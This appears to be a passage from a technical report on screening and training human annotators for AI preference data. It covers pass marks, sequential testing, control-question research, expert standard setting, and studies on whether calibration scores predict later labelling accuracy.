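This calculation treats a rejected strong candidate as a permanent loss. If many applicants are waiting, the team only has to test another one, which argues for a higher pass mark. If a fifth of applicants are strong, the 23-of-30 rule requires about 5.0 tests for each strong annotator admitted, and the 27-of-31 rule requires about 6.2. The stricter rule reduces the number of weak annotators admitted per strong one from 1.13 to 0.12.

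Testing annotators can be cheap. *QuALITY* (2021), a reading-comprehension dataset, paid $5 to everyone who completed its qualification task and another $5 to those who passed. With 148 people completing the task and 45 passing, the total was $965, or about $21 per person admitted. A few more tests cost little compared with paying for thousands of labels per annotator. The balance may be reversed for physicians or speakers of a rare language, because there may be no other candidates to test.

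### Stopping early

A fixed test gives everyone the same number of questions, although some candidates reveal their ability early. Abraham Wald, a statistician, worked out in the 1940s how to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. To distinguish 90% from 70% accuracy with a 5% chance of error either way, the team keeps a running total that starts at 0:

- a right answer adds ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.251
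- a wrong answer subtracts ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.099
- the candidate passes at +2.944 and fails at −2.944, which is ln(0.95/0.05)

A candidate who gets the first twelve questions right scores 3.02 and passes, while one who gets the first three wrong scores −3.30 and fails. One wrong answer cancels more than four right ones because a strong candidate makes few mistakes. The team can look up the result in a small table instead of calculating logarithms during the test.

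| Wrong answers so far | Fails with this many right or fewer | Passes with this many right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12 |
| 1 | – | 17 |
| 2 | – | 21 |
| 3 | 1 | 25 |
| 4 | 5 | 30 |
| 5 | 10 | 34 |

The average test length is roughly the expected final total divided by the average change per question. A 90% candidate's total rises by 0.9 × 0.251 − 0.1 × 1.099 = 0.116 per question and ends at 0.95 × 2.944 − 0.05 × 2.944 = 2.65 on average, so the test takes about 23 questions. A 70% candidate's total falls by 0.154 per question, so the test takes about 17. Real averages are a little higher because the last answer usually carries the total past the limit. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 39 questions, based on the normal approximation used earlier for pairs of 0.70 certainty.

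Borderline candidates need the most questions. The score of someone with 80% accuracy hardly drifts toward a pass or a fail, so a decision takes roughly 30 questions on average and sometimes far more. The team should set a maximum, perhaps 40, and decide in advance what happens to people who reach it.

Wald's rule also assumes that every question separates the two groups equally well, which is far from true of the 30-pair set. Eight of its pairs are clear to almost everyone, so if they came first, a candidate who had never read the rubric would probably collect 2.01 points, two thirds of the way to a pass. The team could give each question its own values from the pilot. On an edge case that 97% of people who know the rubric get right and 40% of the others do, a right answer adds 0.886 and a wrong one subtracts 2.996. With pairs like this, four right answers would pass a candidate and a single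 mistake at the start would fail one. A pilot of 40 people can't establish these figures precisely enough to reject someone for one mistake, so it is safer to use the more cautious values and draw only on moderate and hard pairs.

The traps should be ordered so that the early questions cover all four rules. Otherwise, a candidate who passes after 12 questions may have met no safety question. If different people see different questions, the team needs a larger stock of pairs, which should also make the traps harder to recognise. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which workers recognised and flagged gold questions that came from a small pool.

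### Research on the number of control questions

The best-known answer to "how many?" is a square-root rule. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, asked how many control questions, meaning questions with known answers, to include when each worker can answer only ℓ questions in total. Their workers estimated quantities such as prices. In the simplest model, each worker has a constant bias, for example guessing every price too low, plus random error. The team measures the bias on k control questions, subtracts it from the worker's other estimates and averages the results across workers. The mean squared error is then proportional to

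(1 + 1/k)/(ℓ − k)

More control questions improve the correction but leave fewer questions for real work. For ℓ answers, the error is lowest with about √ℓ control questions, or 10 for 100 answers and 32 for 1,000. The error changes little near this optimum. For 1,000 answers, using 10 or 100 control questions instead of 32 raises it by only about 5%. If workers differ in how erratic they are instead of in bias, the best number is about √(2ℓ). If they differ in both, it is about √(3ℓ).

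A team needs far fewer control questions if it also learns about workers by comparing their answers on the real questions. The best number is then about ℓ divided by the square root of the number of items. This depends on modelling the workers correctly. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated workers with biases and analysed them as if they had none, the comparison method did best when almost half of all questions were controls, and even then it made larger errors than the simpler method. The square-root rule matched the best number well for forecasts of American football games but was somewhat low for household prices.

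The rule is for correcting and combining answers when everyone stays in the pool, so its figure of about 30 questions for an annotator who will label 1,000 pairs doesn't carry over to a calibration set. If a worker guesses every price 10% too low, the team can adjust the guesses. It can't correct Ana's preference for long answers that way, and when most pairs get only one label, as in InstructGPT, there is nothing to average. A longer job still justifies a longer test, because a bad screening decision affects more labels.

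Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, come closer to admission. They assume that every worker has taken a qualifying exam, usually of 10 questions, and choose which ones to hire. For two-choice questions, a worker who gets a share w of n exam questions right is worth

(2w − 1)² − 4w(1 − w)/(n − 1)

The second term penalizes uncertainty, so a score of 80% has a value of 0.34 on a 30-question exam but only 0.29 on a 10-question exam. The value of a group is the sum of its members' values divided by the square root of its size. If four candidates score 10, 9, 8 and 7 out of 10, their values are 1.00, 0.60, 0.29 and 0.07. The best candidate alone gives a group value of 1.00, the best two 1.13, the best three 1.09 and all four 0.98, so the method selects the best two to hire.

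In tests that included general-knowledge questions and bird photographs, Li and Liu's method selected fewer than ten workers, who did about as well as much larger groups and sometimes better. When they varied the exam from 3 to 45 questions in a simulation, longer exams gave better results. This supports being selective, but they judged a group by its weighted vote, which is unsuitable for deciding which preference annotators to admit. Under that measure, a worker who gets 0 out of 10 is worth 1.00, as much as one who gets everything right, because the team can reverse that worker's votes.

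Bragg and colleagues' program decides after each answer whether to give the worker another hidden gold question, give real work, or dismiss the worker and hire a replacement. It assumes two classes of workers and estimates how common and how accurate each class is as it runs. It allows for workers who start well and later lapse into guessing. If workers never lapse, all the testing belongs at the beginning. In simulations with lapses, the program tested new workers at the start, then made about one question in six a gold question, and added more if a worker missed one. Its advantage over a fixed schedule was clearest where skilled workers were scarce.

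They also replayed real workers' answers to a task of matching a name in a sentence to the right Wikipedia entry. Under the fixed policy, each worker answered seven questions at the start, and anyone who missed more than one was dismissed.

| Dataset | Accuracy without testing | Seven questions at the start | Adaptive testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinWiki | 79.8% | 87.5% | 90.8% |
| Rajpal | 84.9% | 86.8% | 87.7% |
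| LinTag | 76.3% | 78.4% | 79.6% |

A seven-question test is crude, and a worker with 70% accuracy passes it a third of the time. It still raised accuracy in all three datasets. It helped most in LinWiki, where some inaccurate workers had answered many questions. In the other two, poor workers tended to leave early on their own. No policy reached the 85% target in LinTag, because few of its workers were that accurate. The replay shuffled each worker's answers, which removes any drift in accuracy and so overstates how well a test at the start works. Bragg and colleagues limit their method to questions with objective answers, so the results apply best to pairs that can be decided by a checkable fault or a clear rule.

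### Setting the mark by expert judgement

None of this research establishes what accuracy is good enough. Examiners for medical and other professional licences have faced that problem for decades, and many use the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a borderline candidate, someone who is only just competent to do the job. For each question, every expert estimates the chance that this person would answer correctly. Each expert adds up their estimates to get a suggested pass mark, and the panel averages the suggestions.

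For the 30-pair set, an expert might put the borderline annotator's chance at 95% on each of the 8 clear pairs, 85% on the 11 moderate ones and 75% on the 11 hard ones:

8 × 0.95 + 11 × 0.85 + 11 × 0.75 = 25.2

That suggests a pass mark of 25. If a colleague arrives at 21, the two of them should discuss the questions on which they differ most. They may disagree about how hard a pair is or about how good an annotator has to be, and only the second is a disagreement about the standard. Many panels then look at real candidates' results and estimate again. Here, the pilot can supply those results.

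The method adjusts the mark to the difficulty of the questions, unlike a fixed mark such as 80%. If the team replaces five moderate pairs with hard ones, the sum drops to 24.7 but the standard stays the same. However, the mark depends on how the panel imagines a hypothetical borderline candidate, and a different panel could well imagine someone better or worse. The borderline candidate also passes only about half the time. The team can raise the mark by one standard deviation, about 2 questions here, if wrong labels would be especially harmful, or lower it by the same amount if candidates are scarce.

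Examiners can also base the pass mark on people instead of questions. In the contrasting-groups method, they give the test to people whose work they already know to be either good or not good enough, then choose the score that best separates the two groups. A team with existing annotators could do this, but the pass mark for its first calibration set will have to rely on judgement.

### A separate bar for safety

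A total score lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Safety decides only six of the 30 pairs, so if the pass mark is 23, a candidate could miss all six, get everything else right, and pass with 24. A similar weakness in judging brevity may be tolerable, but an annotator who reliably prefers quick, dangerous advice shouldn't pass by being good at spotting flattery.

*QuALITY* combined three separate pass marks in one test. Candidates read a passage of about 3,000 words and answered ten multiple-choice questions, two of them deliberately ambiguous. To pass, they had to miss no more than one of the unambiguous questions, and recognise at least one ambiguous question as ambiguous and at least half of the unambiguous ones as clear. Someone who called every question ambiguous would meet the second condition and fail the third. Only 30% of candidates passed.

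Each additional pass mark makes it more likely that a good candidate will fail by bad luck. A candidate with a 95% chance of meeting each of three independent pass marks has only an 86% chance of meeting all of them. Chance also has a larger effect on scores in short sections. Suppose the safety section has two clear pairs and four edge cases, and the team requires 5 of the 6 to be correct. People who don't know the safety rule might get 97% of the clear pairs and 40% of the edge cases right, and 17% of them would pass. Adding two more edge cases and requiring 7 of 8 cuts this to 4%, while about 98% of people who know the rule still pass.

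The safety bar can screen out people who misunderstand the rule, but it can't show that a candidate is highly accurate. By the Wilson interval, a candidate who gets all eight safety pairs right could have a true accuracy as low as 68%, and would need 73 right answers in a row to raise that lower limit to 95%.

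## Whether the test predicts later work, and sooner than production does

A pass mark sorts candidates by their accuracy on pairs like those in the test, but what the developer needs is accuracy on the thousands of pairs that come afterwards. The case for testing people first rests on three premises:

1. People who score higher on the test label more accurately in production.
2. Production alone takes a long time to show who is accurate.
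3. People work in production much as they did in the test.

The third premise is needed as well as the first, though it may look like a repeat. In the best-controlled studies of the first premise, the "later work" was another session of the same study, so applying their results to a real job depends on the third.

### Essay raters and crowd workers

The most direct evidence comes from exam scoring. Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, studied raters for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. Each of the 45 raters scored a calibration set of 75 essays, then 100 more that stood in for ordinary work. All the essays answered the same retired question, and experts had set the correct scores beforehand.

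Raters who were more accurate on the calibration set were also more accurate on the later essays. Longer tests were more reliable and correlated more strongly with later accuracy, though even a 10-essay test correlated reasonably well.

Longer tests would predict later work better simply because chance affects their scores less. Suppose annotators' accuracy averages 85% with a standard deviation of 7 points, each annotator's accuracy stays the same between the test and the work, and the team scores everyone on 100 later answers.

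| Questions in the test | Expected correlation with the later score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.66 |
| 75 | 0.77 |

People in this example work exactly as they did in the test, but scores on a 10-question test still correlate at only 0.48 with scores on later work, because luck affects both. So a modest correlation doesn't show that people behaved differently once they had the job.

Ricker-Pedley also found that the 10-essay test gave raters the same pass or fail result as the full 75-essay test 87% of the time, so about six of the 45 raters got a different result. The 87% is hard to judge without knowing how many raters passed the full test. If 80% did, a short test that passed everyone would match it 80% of the time. The 87% also measures agreement with the full test rather than with later work.

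A stricter rule, under which raters also had to avoid any large error, correlated better with later accuracy but made the short tests much worse at sorting people, probably because large errors are rare. A rater who makes one on 2% of essays has a 78% chance of making at least one in 75 essays, but only an 18% chance in 10. Most such raters would fail the long test and pass the short one. In preference labelling, the nearest equivalent is calling the worse response "much better". Such answers are worth recording, but their absence from a short test is only weak evidence that a rater won't give them later.

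In *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, Attali (2016) recruited 48 complete beginners on MTurk, with no entry requirements. They spent an average of 32 minutes scoring 20 essays from 1 to 6, and saw the correct score after each essay. An exact match earned three points, a score one point off earned one, and the pass mark was 38 out of 60. Eighteen people passed, and 14 of them then scored 100 more essays without feedback. Attali compared these 14 with 16 raters who had been scoring the same kind of essay for at least nine months.

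The new raters' scores had a median correlation of 0.77 with the correct scores, compared with 0.88 for the experienced raters. That comparison favours the experienced group, because Attali calculated the correct scores from the experienced raters' own scores. He found no significant difference between the groups on two fairer measures, which were how well their scores matched the same students' marks on a second essay and the students' results on a reading and reasoning test. The new raters' scores also followed essay length less closely than the experienced raters'.

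Among the 14 people who went on to score more essays, test points had a correlation of 0.73 with later accuracy, though with so few people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.91. The seven who scored lowest on the test had a median correlation of 0.74 with the correct essay scores, compared with 0.82 for the seven who scored highest. The 30 people who failed scored no further essays, so nobody knows how much worse they would have been.

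Studies of crowd work also find a link, but it can be weak. In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016), workers answered small questions to help locate software faults. Their scores on a qualification test correlated at 0.13 (Kendall's tau) with their later correct answers. If you picked two workers who differed on both, the one with the higher test score would have done better about 57% of the time. Test scores still predicted correct answers better than the workers' professions did. The paper compares workers who scored 60%, 80% and 100%, which would fit a test of only five questions, and a test that short can't predict much.

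A test doesn't necessarily work just because few of the people who pass it are later blocked. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), 346 people took a test on marking disease names in medical abstracts, and 145 passed and did some of the work. Only one was later blocked for poor answers to hidden gold questions, with an average score of 0.62 out of 1. The average across all workers was 0.764, with a standard deviation of 0.130, so if the scores were roughly normal, about 13% of workers were below 0.62. Most of them probably did too little work to be caught, since 65 of the 145 finished ten abstracts or fewer.

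*Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (2020) compares workers who had passed a qualification test with workers who hadn't taken one. Those who had passed labelled more accurately on both tasks studied, even when their test had used the other task. The paper suggests that qualification tests may partly measure how diligently people answer, whatever the task. Another possibility is that careless people don't bother with tests, in which case simply having a test would help.

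Platform status was a less reliable predictor. On one task, workers with the "master" qualification, which Anthropic relied on for HH-RLHF, were more accurate than those who had passed the matching test, but on the other they were the least accurate group.

If a test mainly measures diligence, Ana is as likely to pass it as Dev. These studies therefore support testing in general more than any particular set of pairs.

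### How far essays resemble preference pairs

Essay raters and preference annotators both judge writing by a rubric, and in both jobs the answer key depends on expert judgement. On either test, someone could try to score well by following a simple habit instead of judging the writing. Attali's experienced raters gave 42% of essays a 4 and another 47% a 3 or a 5. If the correct scores in his test had the same spread, someone who gave every essay a 4 would have earned about 35 points, and the median result was 35. Always choosing the longer response gives no such advantage on the 30-pair set.

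Preference annotation differs from essay scoring mainly in the variety of the material. Both essay studies used the same question for the test and the later work, so raters had already read many answers to it before the later work began. A preference annotator may judge a poem, an answer to a tax question and a piece of code within ten minutes, so doing well on one is weaker evidence of doing well on the next.

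General rubrics also seem harder to apply. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, examined how accurately 1,329 people scored short answers in American school tests. They made larger errors on writing questions, where one rubric covered many questions, than on research questions, which each had their own. Palermo suggests the general rubrics gave raters less direct guidance, but adds that writing quality may simply be more subjective. Preference rubrics are even more general, since four rules may have to cover every possible user prompt.

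The pairs can also change as the language model improves. Its responses get closer in quality, and new faults replace old ones. A test built from last year's responses may not contain the mistakes that annotators now need to catch.

For these reasons, a preference test will probably predict later work less well than the essay tests did, though how much less is unknown. A team can improve the prediction by drawing its test pairs from the same mix of topics as production.

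### How long production takes to show the same thing

A team can also measure an annotator's accuracy during production if some of the pairs have known answers. Suppose the annotator spends three minutes on each pair and the team wants 30 scored answers.

| Source of the 30 answers | Pairs judged | Time | Other labels produced by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration set | 30 | 1.5 hours | 0 |
| 20% hidden gold questions | 150 | 7.5 hours | 120 |
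| 10% hidden gold questions | 300 | 15 hours | 270 |
| 5% hidden gold questions | 600 | 30 hours | 570 |

If 5% of production items are checks with known answers, an annotator with 70% accuracy will produce about 171 wrong labels on the other items before the team has 30 check answers. An annotator with 90% accuracy would produce about 57.

The delay also costs money. At $20 an hour, testing 100 candidates for 1.5 hours each costs $3,000. If the team skips the test and 50 of the 100 turn out to be weak, paying those 50 for 30 hours each costs $30,000 and leaves the team with 28,500 labels it may not want.

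The team could stop sooner by applying Wald's rule to the hidden gold questions. On average, an annotator with 70% accuracy needs to answer about 17 of them, and someone who guesses needs to answer about seven. Because gold questions are 5% of production pairs, this takes about 17 hours (340 pairs) for the first annotator and 7 hours for the second. With the same rule, a calibration test takes about 51 minutes and 21 minutes, so production still takes 20 times as long.

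That ratio depends entirely on how often the team includes questions with known answers. If the first 30 pairs of an annotator's production work were all hidden gold questions, the team would have its 30 answers in 1.5 hours without announcing a test, and the annotator would have less reason to make a special effort. But these pairs couldn't also be used for teaching, and the team would have to take the annotator on before seeing the results.

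A team can also avoid most of the damage to its data by holding back each annotator's labels until it has 30 gold answers from them. It still pays for 30 hours of work, but the bad labels never reach the reward model. The delay matters less on long jobs. At a 5% rate, collecting 30 gold answers takes 600 pairs, which is 3% of the work for someone who will label 20,000. An annotator who will label only 200 pairs gives just ten gold answers at that rate, so the team may never reach a sound verdict.

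Production takes even longer to distinguish annotators when there is no answer key. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool and compared the answers. Suppose each annotator's colleagues are right 80% of the time and everyone's mistakes are independent. An annotator with 90% accuracy then agrees with a colleague on 74% of pairs, and one with 70% accuracy agrees on 62%. Telling the two apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 160 shared pairs, compared with 39 questions from an answer key. At Stiennon's rates, an annotator would need 40 to 80 hours to judge the 800 to 1,600 pairs that include 160 shared ones. Even then, the comparison may favour Ana over Dev.

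The finished model's quality is an even worse way to assess one annotator. *How Humans Help LLMs* points out that this evidence arrives late, reflects the combined work of many annotators and depends on dozens of separate measures. If a new model is slightly too wordy, its scores don't identify the annotator who preferred long answers.

So the second premise is sound as a matter of arithmetic, at least where gold questions are sparse.

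### Working under test conditions

People taking a test know that someone is judging them, try hard, and have to keep it up for only an hour or two. Psychologists call the result maximum performance, as opposed to typical performance, which is how the same people work on an ordinary day. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli drew this distinction in a 1988 study of supermarket cashiers, whose speed in a test was only weakly related to their everyday speed.

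Suppose two annotators both judge 90% of pairs correctly when they pay attention, and both pay attention throughout the test. In production, one pays attention to 95% of pairs and the other to 60%, and both guess on the rest. Their accuracy falls to 88% and 74%, and no test score could have predicted the difference.

Ana, by contrast, prefers fuller answers whether or not anyone is watching, because she believes they are better. A calibration set should therefore be better at detecting misunderstandings than laziness, except in people too careless to try even during a test. Hidden gold questions have to catch the lazy annotators it misses.

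Much of the research on choosing crowd workers had no separate test, so it can't be used to measure the gap between test performance and later work. Li and Liu randomly picked ten items that workers had already answered and treated those as the exam. The workers had no reason to try harder on these ten than on the others. The Prolific experiment with golden questions has the same limitation.

Palermo had data from a real job. To qualify, raters had to get at least 70% on one of two sets of ten responses. They scored each response from 0 to 2, and being off by two points on any response meant failing that set. During the job, 5% of responses already had expert scores, and the raters couldn't see which. This produced 644,670 checked scores, or about 485 per rater.

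Raters who did better in qualification were only slightly more accurate on the job. Each extra percentage point of qualification accuracy went with an average error less than 0.001 of a score point lower. A rater who qualified with 90% instead of 70% would have an average error less than 0.02 points lower, or at most one fewer one-point error in every 50 responses. Raters who had made a two-point error in one set and qualified through the other had an average error 0.02 points higher than others with the same qualification accuracy. So large errors gave some extra information about later accuracy, as they had in Ricker-Pedley's study.

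Raters' experience, level of education and current work as a teacher made no detectable difference to their later accuracy. The test score predicted later accuracy only weakly, but better than any of these three factors.

Individual raters' accuracy also varied from day to day, although the group as a whole neither improved nor declined. Evening raters made slightly larger errors, perhaps because they were tired or got less practice in their shorter shifts. A test taken on a good morning can't reveal either problem. However, *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE® General Test* found traces of calibration's effect for at least three days of scoring.

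Palermo calculates that differences between raters accounted for only about 3% of the variation in errors, and concludes that improving the scoring of difficult responses would help more than improving the selection of raters. The 3% makes the raters seem more alike than they were because it describes single scores, where luck and the difficulty of the response matter far more than the rater. In the same results, the average error is 0.16 and the standard deviation between raters is about 0.06, so a fairly good rater makes about 10 one-point errors per 100 responses and a fairly poor one about 22. Over thousands of responses, that difference is well worth detecting, but the qualification test detected little of it.

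### Why the link looks weaker among people who passed

Palermo's data include only people who qualified, so they can show how well the test ranked those who passed, but not how well it screened out bad raters. Ranking those who passed is the harder task. If they all scored between 23 and 30 out of 30, a good part of the difference between their scores is luck.

Statisticians call this range restriction. Let r be the correlation between test scores and later accuracy among all candidates, and let u be the standard deviation of test scores among those admitted, divided by the standard deviation among all candidates. The correlation among those admitted is then

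ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose r is 0.5 and the scores follow a normal curve.

| Who is admitted | u | Correlation among those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Top fifth | 0.47 | 0.26 |

The test is equally good in every row. A team that admits the top fifth and finds a correlation of 0.26 among them would be wrong to drop the test, because it had already screened out most of the weaker candidates.

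A low correlation among the people a test admits can mean that the test is useless or that it has already removed the worst candidates, and data about those people alone can't show which. Palermo's result fits a useful test that had removed the worst candidates, but it also fits a test whose ten questions were too few to measure anyone well. Both are probably true to some extent. Attali's correlation of 0.73 is striking partly because it was measured after more than 60% of the candidates had been excluded.

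### Leaving annotators out afterwards

The best-known result on excluding preference annotators seems to count against selection. Stiennon and colleagues found that removing labels annotators had given with low confidence before training made the reward model less accurate, even though these labels were less useful than the confident ones. Leaving out annotators who agreed less often with the researchers "did not help". The team gives no figures for either comparison.

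By then, every annotator had passed a minimum standard for speed and agreement with the researchers, and the team had fired the lowest performers. Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the strongest on the easiest. Even the weakest did much better than guessing, so the experiment could only remove fairly good annotators, another case of range restriction.

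Removing labels also differs from replacing them. When mistakes are random, a label is worth roughly (2a − 1)², where a is the annotator's accuracy. This is the main term in Li and Liu's formula for choosing workers. It gives 0.29 for an annotator with 77% accuracy and 0.09 for one with 65%. Suppose the first annotator provides 80 of every 100 labels and the second provides 20.

| What the team does | Labels | Total worth |
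|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 100 | 25.1 |
| Removes the weaker annotator's labels | 80 | 23.3 |
| Has the stronger annotator do all 100 | 100 | 29.2 |

Stiennon's team compared keeping the weaker labels with removing them, and found that removing them made the dataset worse. They did not compare either option with never hiring the weaker annotator, which makes the dataset better and is what a screening test tries to achieve. Their finding therefore supports keeping labels that a team has already paid for, but it is weak evidence against testing candidates.

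The calculation assumes that mistakes are random. Ana's mistakes all favour long answers, so leaving her out could help even if nobody replaced her. Stiennon's annotators had practised with feedback on the researchers' choices, which may have left few of them with a bias like hers.

How the team measured accuracy may matter too. When choosing between reward models, the team tested them on labels from the same annotators, using only labels confident enough that researchers should agree with about 80% of them. If the weaker annotators' labels stayed in that test set, a model trained without those labels would have been at a slight disadvantage.

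The language models in *Two Minds Better Than One* and *RLTHF* improved when researchers removed or reversed suspect labels. But both projects filtered labels rather than annotators, and did so after the labeling was done. Ghafouri and colleagues filtered annotators by consistency but left open whether a reward model would benefit.

Neither these studies nor the developers' descriptions of their own screening tests follow candidates from an admission score to a reward model trained on their labels. The evidence for the first premise covers only the accuracy of individual annotators. It is reasonable to infer that more accurate annotators make a better reward model, but none of these sources tests this for annotators chosen by a calibration set.

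A large developer could fairly easily test whether calibration scores predict later work. It would give everyone the calibration set, put a random sample of candidates to work whatever their scores, and hold back their labels. It could then use hidden gold questions to measure how well the scores predicted accuracy across the whole range of candidates. Studying only those who passed would shrink the correlation. About 85 people would give a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. The developer could next train two reward models, one on labels from high scorers and one on the same number of labels from the whole sample, and compare both on pairs that experts had settled. Without equal numbers of labels, the comparison would have the same problem as Stiennon's.

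## How annotators learn the rubric from calibration questions

A team that uses its calibration set only for screening will reject Ana. If it could teach her to put rule 1 before her preference for fuller answers, it would gain a careful annotator. OpenAI wrote teaching material based on annotators' mistakes on PRM800K, but most of the evidence on whether such teaching works comes from crowd workers doing other tasks.

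### One rule, from the first answer to the next pair

Suppose Ana gets a practice pair with the prompt "Write me a one-line reply turning down a wedding invitation." Response A is "Thank you so much for inviting us, but sadly we can't make it." Response B is a gracious four-sentence note that congratulates the couple and offers to meet after the honeymoon.

1. **Ana commits to an answer.** She picks B because it is warmer and says more. If she had seen the answer first, she might have agreed with it and never noticed that she would have chosen differently.
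2. **She sees the key and the rule that decided it.** The answer is A, by rule 1, because the user asked for one line.
3. **She revises her reading of the rule.** She had taken "follow the instruction" to mean "deal with what the user asked about", and B does that. She now sees that the rule also covers the length and form the user asked for.
4. **She meets the same rule in a new pair.** The prompt is "Name one thing to check before buying a used car." One response names the service history, and the other lists eight things. If Ana picks the first and gives rule 1 as the reason, the new reading has probably stuck.

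The explanation in step 2 needs to tell Ana why A is better. If it says only "A is better", it repeats the key and leaves her to guess the reason. She might conclude that the team dislikes sentiment, honeymoons, or long answers in general. A useful explanation would be: "A. Rule 1: the user asked for one line, and B has four sentences. B is warmer, and would have won if the user had asked for a warm note." Ana can then see which words in the prompt decided the answer, and when the same rule would favour B.

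*Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback* (Wendler, Leusner and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 36 experienced essay raters at Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE. The raters wanted feedback on their accuracy to be immediate and concise, and to explain why a score was wrong. Less experienced raters wanted it more often. The survey measured what raters found useful, which may differ from what made them more accurate.

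Workplace psychologists use a similar cycle, called frame-of-reference training, to teach managers to rate employees. Trainees rate examples of performance, compare their ratings with experts' ratings, and hear which behaviour justified each expert rating. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review of rater training found this the most effective single method for making ratings more accurate. However, these trainees can usually question a trainer, while annotators working through a calibration set have to rely on written explanations.

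### Trying first or reading an example

*Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) tested the "answer first, then see the solution" format against other kinds of training, and the format did badly. The experiment gave MTurk workers questions that took several web searches to answer. Each group started with between 362 and 397 people and had different training before the same five test questions.

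| Training | Accuracy on test questions | Share of starters who finished at least one test question | Average pay for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 53% | $0 |
| Solved two extra questions | 54% | 25% | $2.43 |
| Solved two, seeing an expert's solution after each | 51% | 26% | $2.44 |
| Read two expert solutions | 61% | 52% | $0.20 |
| Checked two other workers' solutions | 55% | 44% | $1.00 |

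Reading expert solutions was clearly better than no training. Trying first and then seeing the solution was the weakest of the four kinds of training, and its 3-point advantage over no training could easily be chance. Dropout doesn't explain the low score, because the quarter of that group who finished a test question were presumably the more persistent people, which should have raised it.

Doroudi and colleagues suspect that people who had just tried a question read the expert's solution only to see what they had got wrong, as students do with a marked assignment. The errors fit this explanation. Many questions took several steps, and a common mistake was to give the result of an early step as the final answer. Such answers made up 16% to 31% of the wrong answers in the try-first group, depending on the question, compared with 31% to 61% among untrained workers. The try-first group had the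 lowest share on all four questions where this mistake was possible. The format therefore taught people to avoid this mistake, but apparently not how to search better.

That is less discouraging for preference annotation than the overall accuracy suggests. Ana needs to stop making one mistake, not learn a new way of reading responses, and the try-first format seems to be good at correcting a single mistake. Someone who has never worked with a ranked rubric also needs to learn the method, so it makes sense to show them a couple of worked examples before the practice questions. Two may be enough, since some workers in a pilot found it unreasonable to have to review three before starting.

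Doroudi and colleagues also suggest getting people to study the expert's approach by asking how it differed from their own, but they did not test this. For preference annotation, the question could be "What would the user have to say for B to be the better response?" Ana can answer that only if she understands why B lost. People who picked A should get the question too, since the researchers suspect that workers who got the training questions right may have relaxed on the later ones.

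Checking other people's work can also make someone think about the rules. In a second experiment, workers who checked one short and one long solution from other workers scored 59%, the same as those who read expert solutions. Workers who checked randomly chosen solutions scored 57%. The researchers then picked out 34 people who had happened to check a medium-length solution and a long one. This group scored 69%, but the researchers chose it after seeing the earlier results, so the finding needs to be replicated. It made no clear difference whether the checked solution was correct.

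For preference pairs, a team could show a candidate another annotator's choice and reason, such as "B, because it's friendlier", and ask whether the reason follows from the rubric. The team would be wise to reveal the correct answer afterwards, because a plausible but bad reason may persuade candidates more when they judge responses than it would in a web search.

### Practice combined with screening

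In most experiments that report large gains from training, the researchers also removed people who did badly in the training. In *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015) compared ways to get better labels from crowd workers, including screening, training and bonuses. They collected 68,000 labels under 34 conditions, with 40 workers in each. The tasks included estimating how many people were in a photograph, judging the sentiment of a tweet and finding the word that didn't belong in a list.

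Workers in the screening condition had to answer four of five reading-comprehension questions correctly. Those in the training condition saw rules and examples for the task, then had to label eight of ten items correctly. A third group did both. Screening and training both improved the labels. On the more subjective tasks, accuracy ranged from 55% to 80% without either and from 65% to 90% with them. With screening and training in place, paying a bonus for matching the majority made almost no difference.

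However, the training condition was also a screening test. Someone with 60% accuracy who learned nothing from the examples would have had a 17% chance of getting at least eight of ten right, while someone with 90% accuracy would have had a 93% chance. The workers who reached the real task would therefore have been better than average even if the training taught them nothing. One of the two accuracy measures was also agreement with the most common answer, which rises whenever training makes people think alike. The results also held for agreement with an outside standard, so conformity can't be the whole explanation.

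The most impressive gain comes from gated instruction. In *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016) had workers mark facts that a sentence stated about a person, such as nationality or place of residence. Workers had to mark only what the sentence said directly, a rule that many people would break without training. If a sentence says that someone works in Paris, marking Paris as the person's home is an error, however likely it is that the person lives there.

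Workers started with a tutorial in which they labelled practice sentences, got an explanation for each mistake, and had to correct every error before going on. They then answered five screening questions, again with feedback, and anyone who got most of them wrong had to leave. The researchers had chosen these questions because people who hadn't understood the criteria tended to miss them, so they were edge cases in the sense used here. During the real work, workers answered more gold questions without feedback and had to keep at least 80% accuracy on the most recent ten.

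An earlier project had collected labels for the same sentences using control questions but no tutorial. Liu and colleagues checked 200 sentences by hand and compared the two sets of labels.

| | Earlier project | Gated instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of marked facts that the sentence really stated | 50% | 77% |
| Share of stated facts that workers marked | 70% | 78% |

The measure in the first row improved much more, as expected if workers had learned to stop inferring things the sentence didn't say. But the workers, the website and the screening also differed between the projects, so nobody can tell how much the explanations contributed. The researchers also added each set of labels to the training data of a system that extracts facts from text. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures in the table, rose from 0.40 to 0.43 with the earlier labels and to 0.47 with the new ones.

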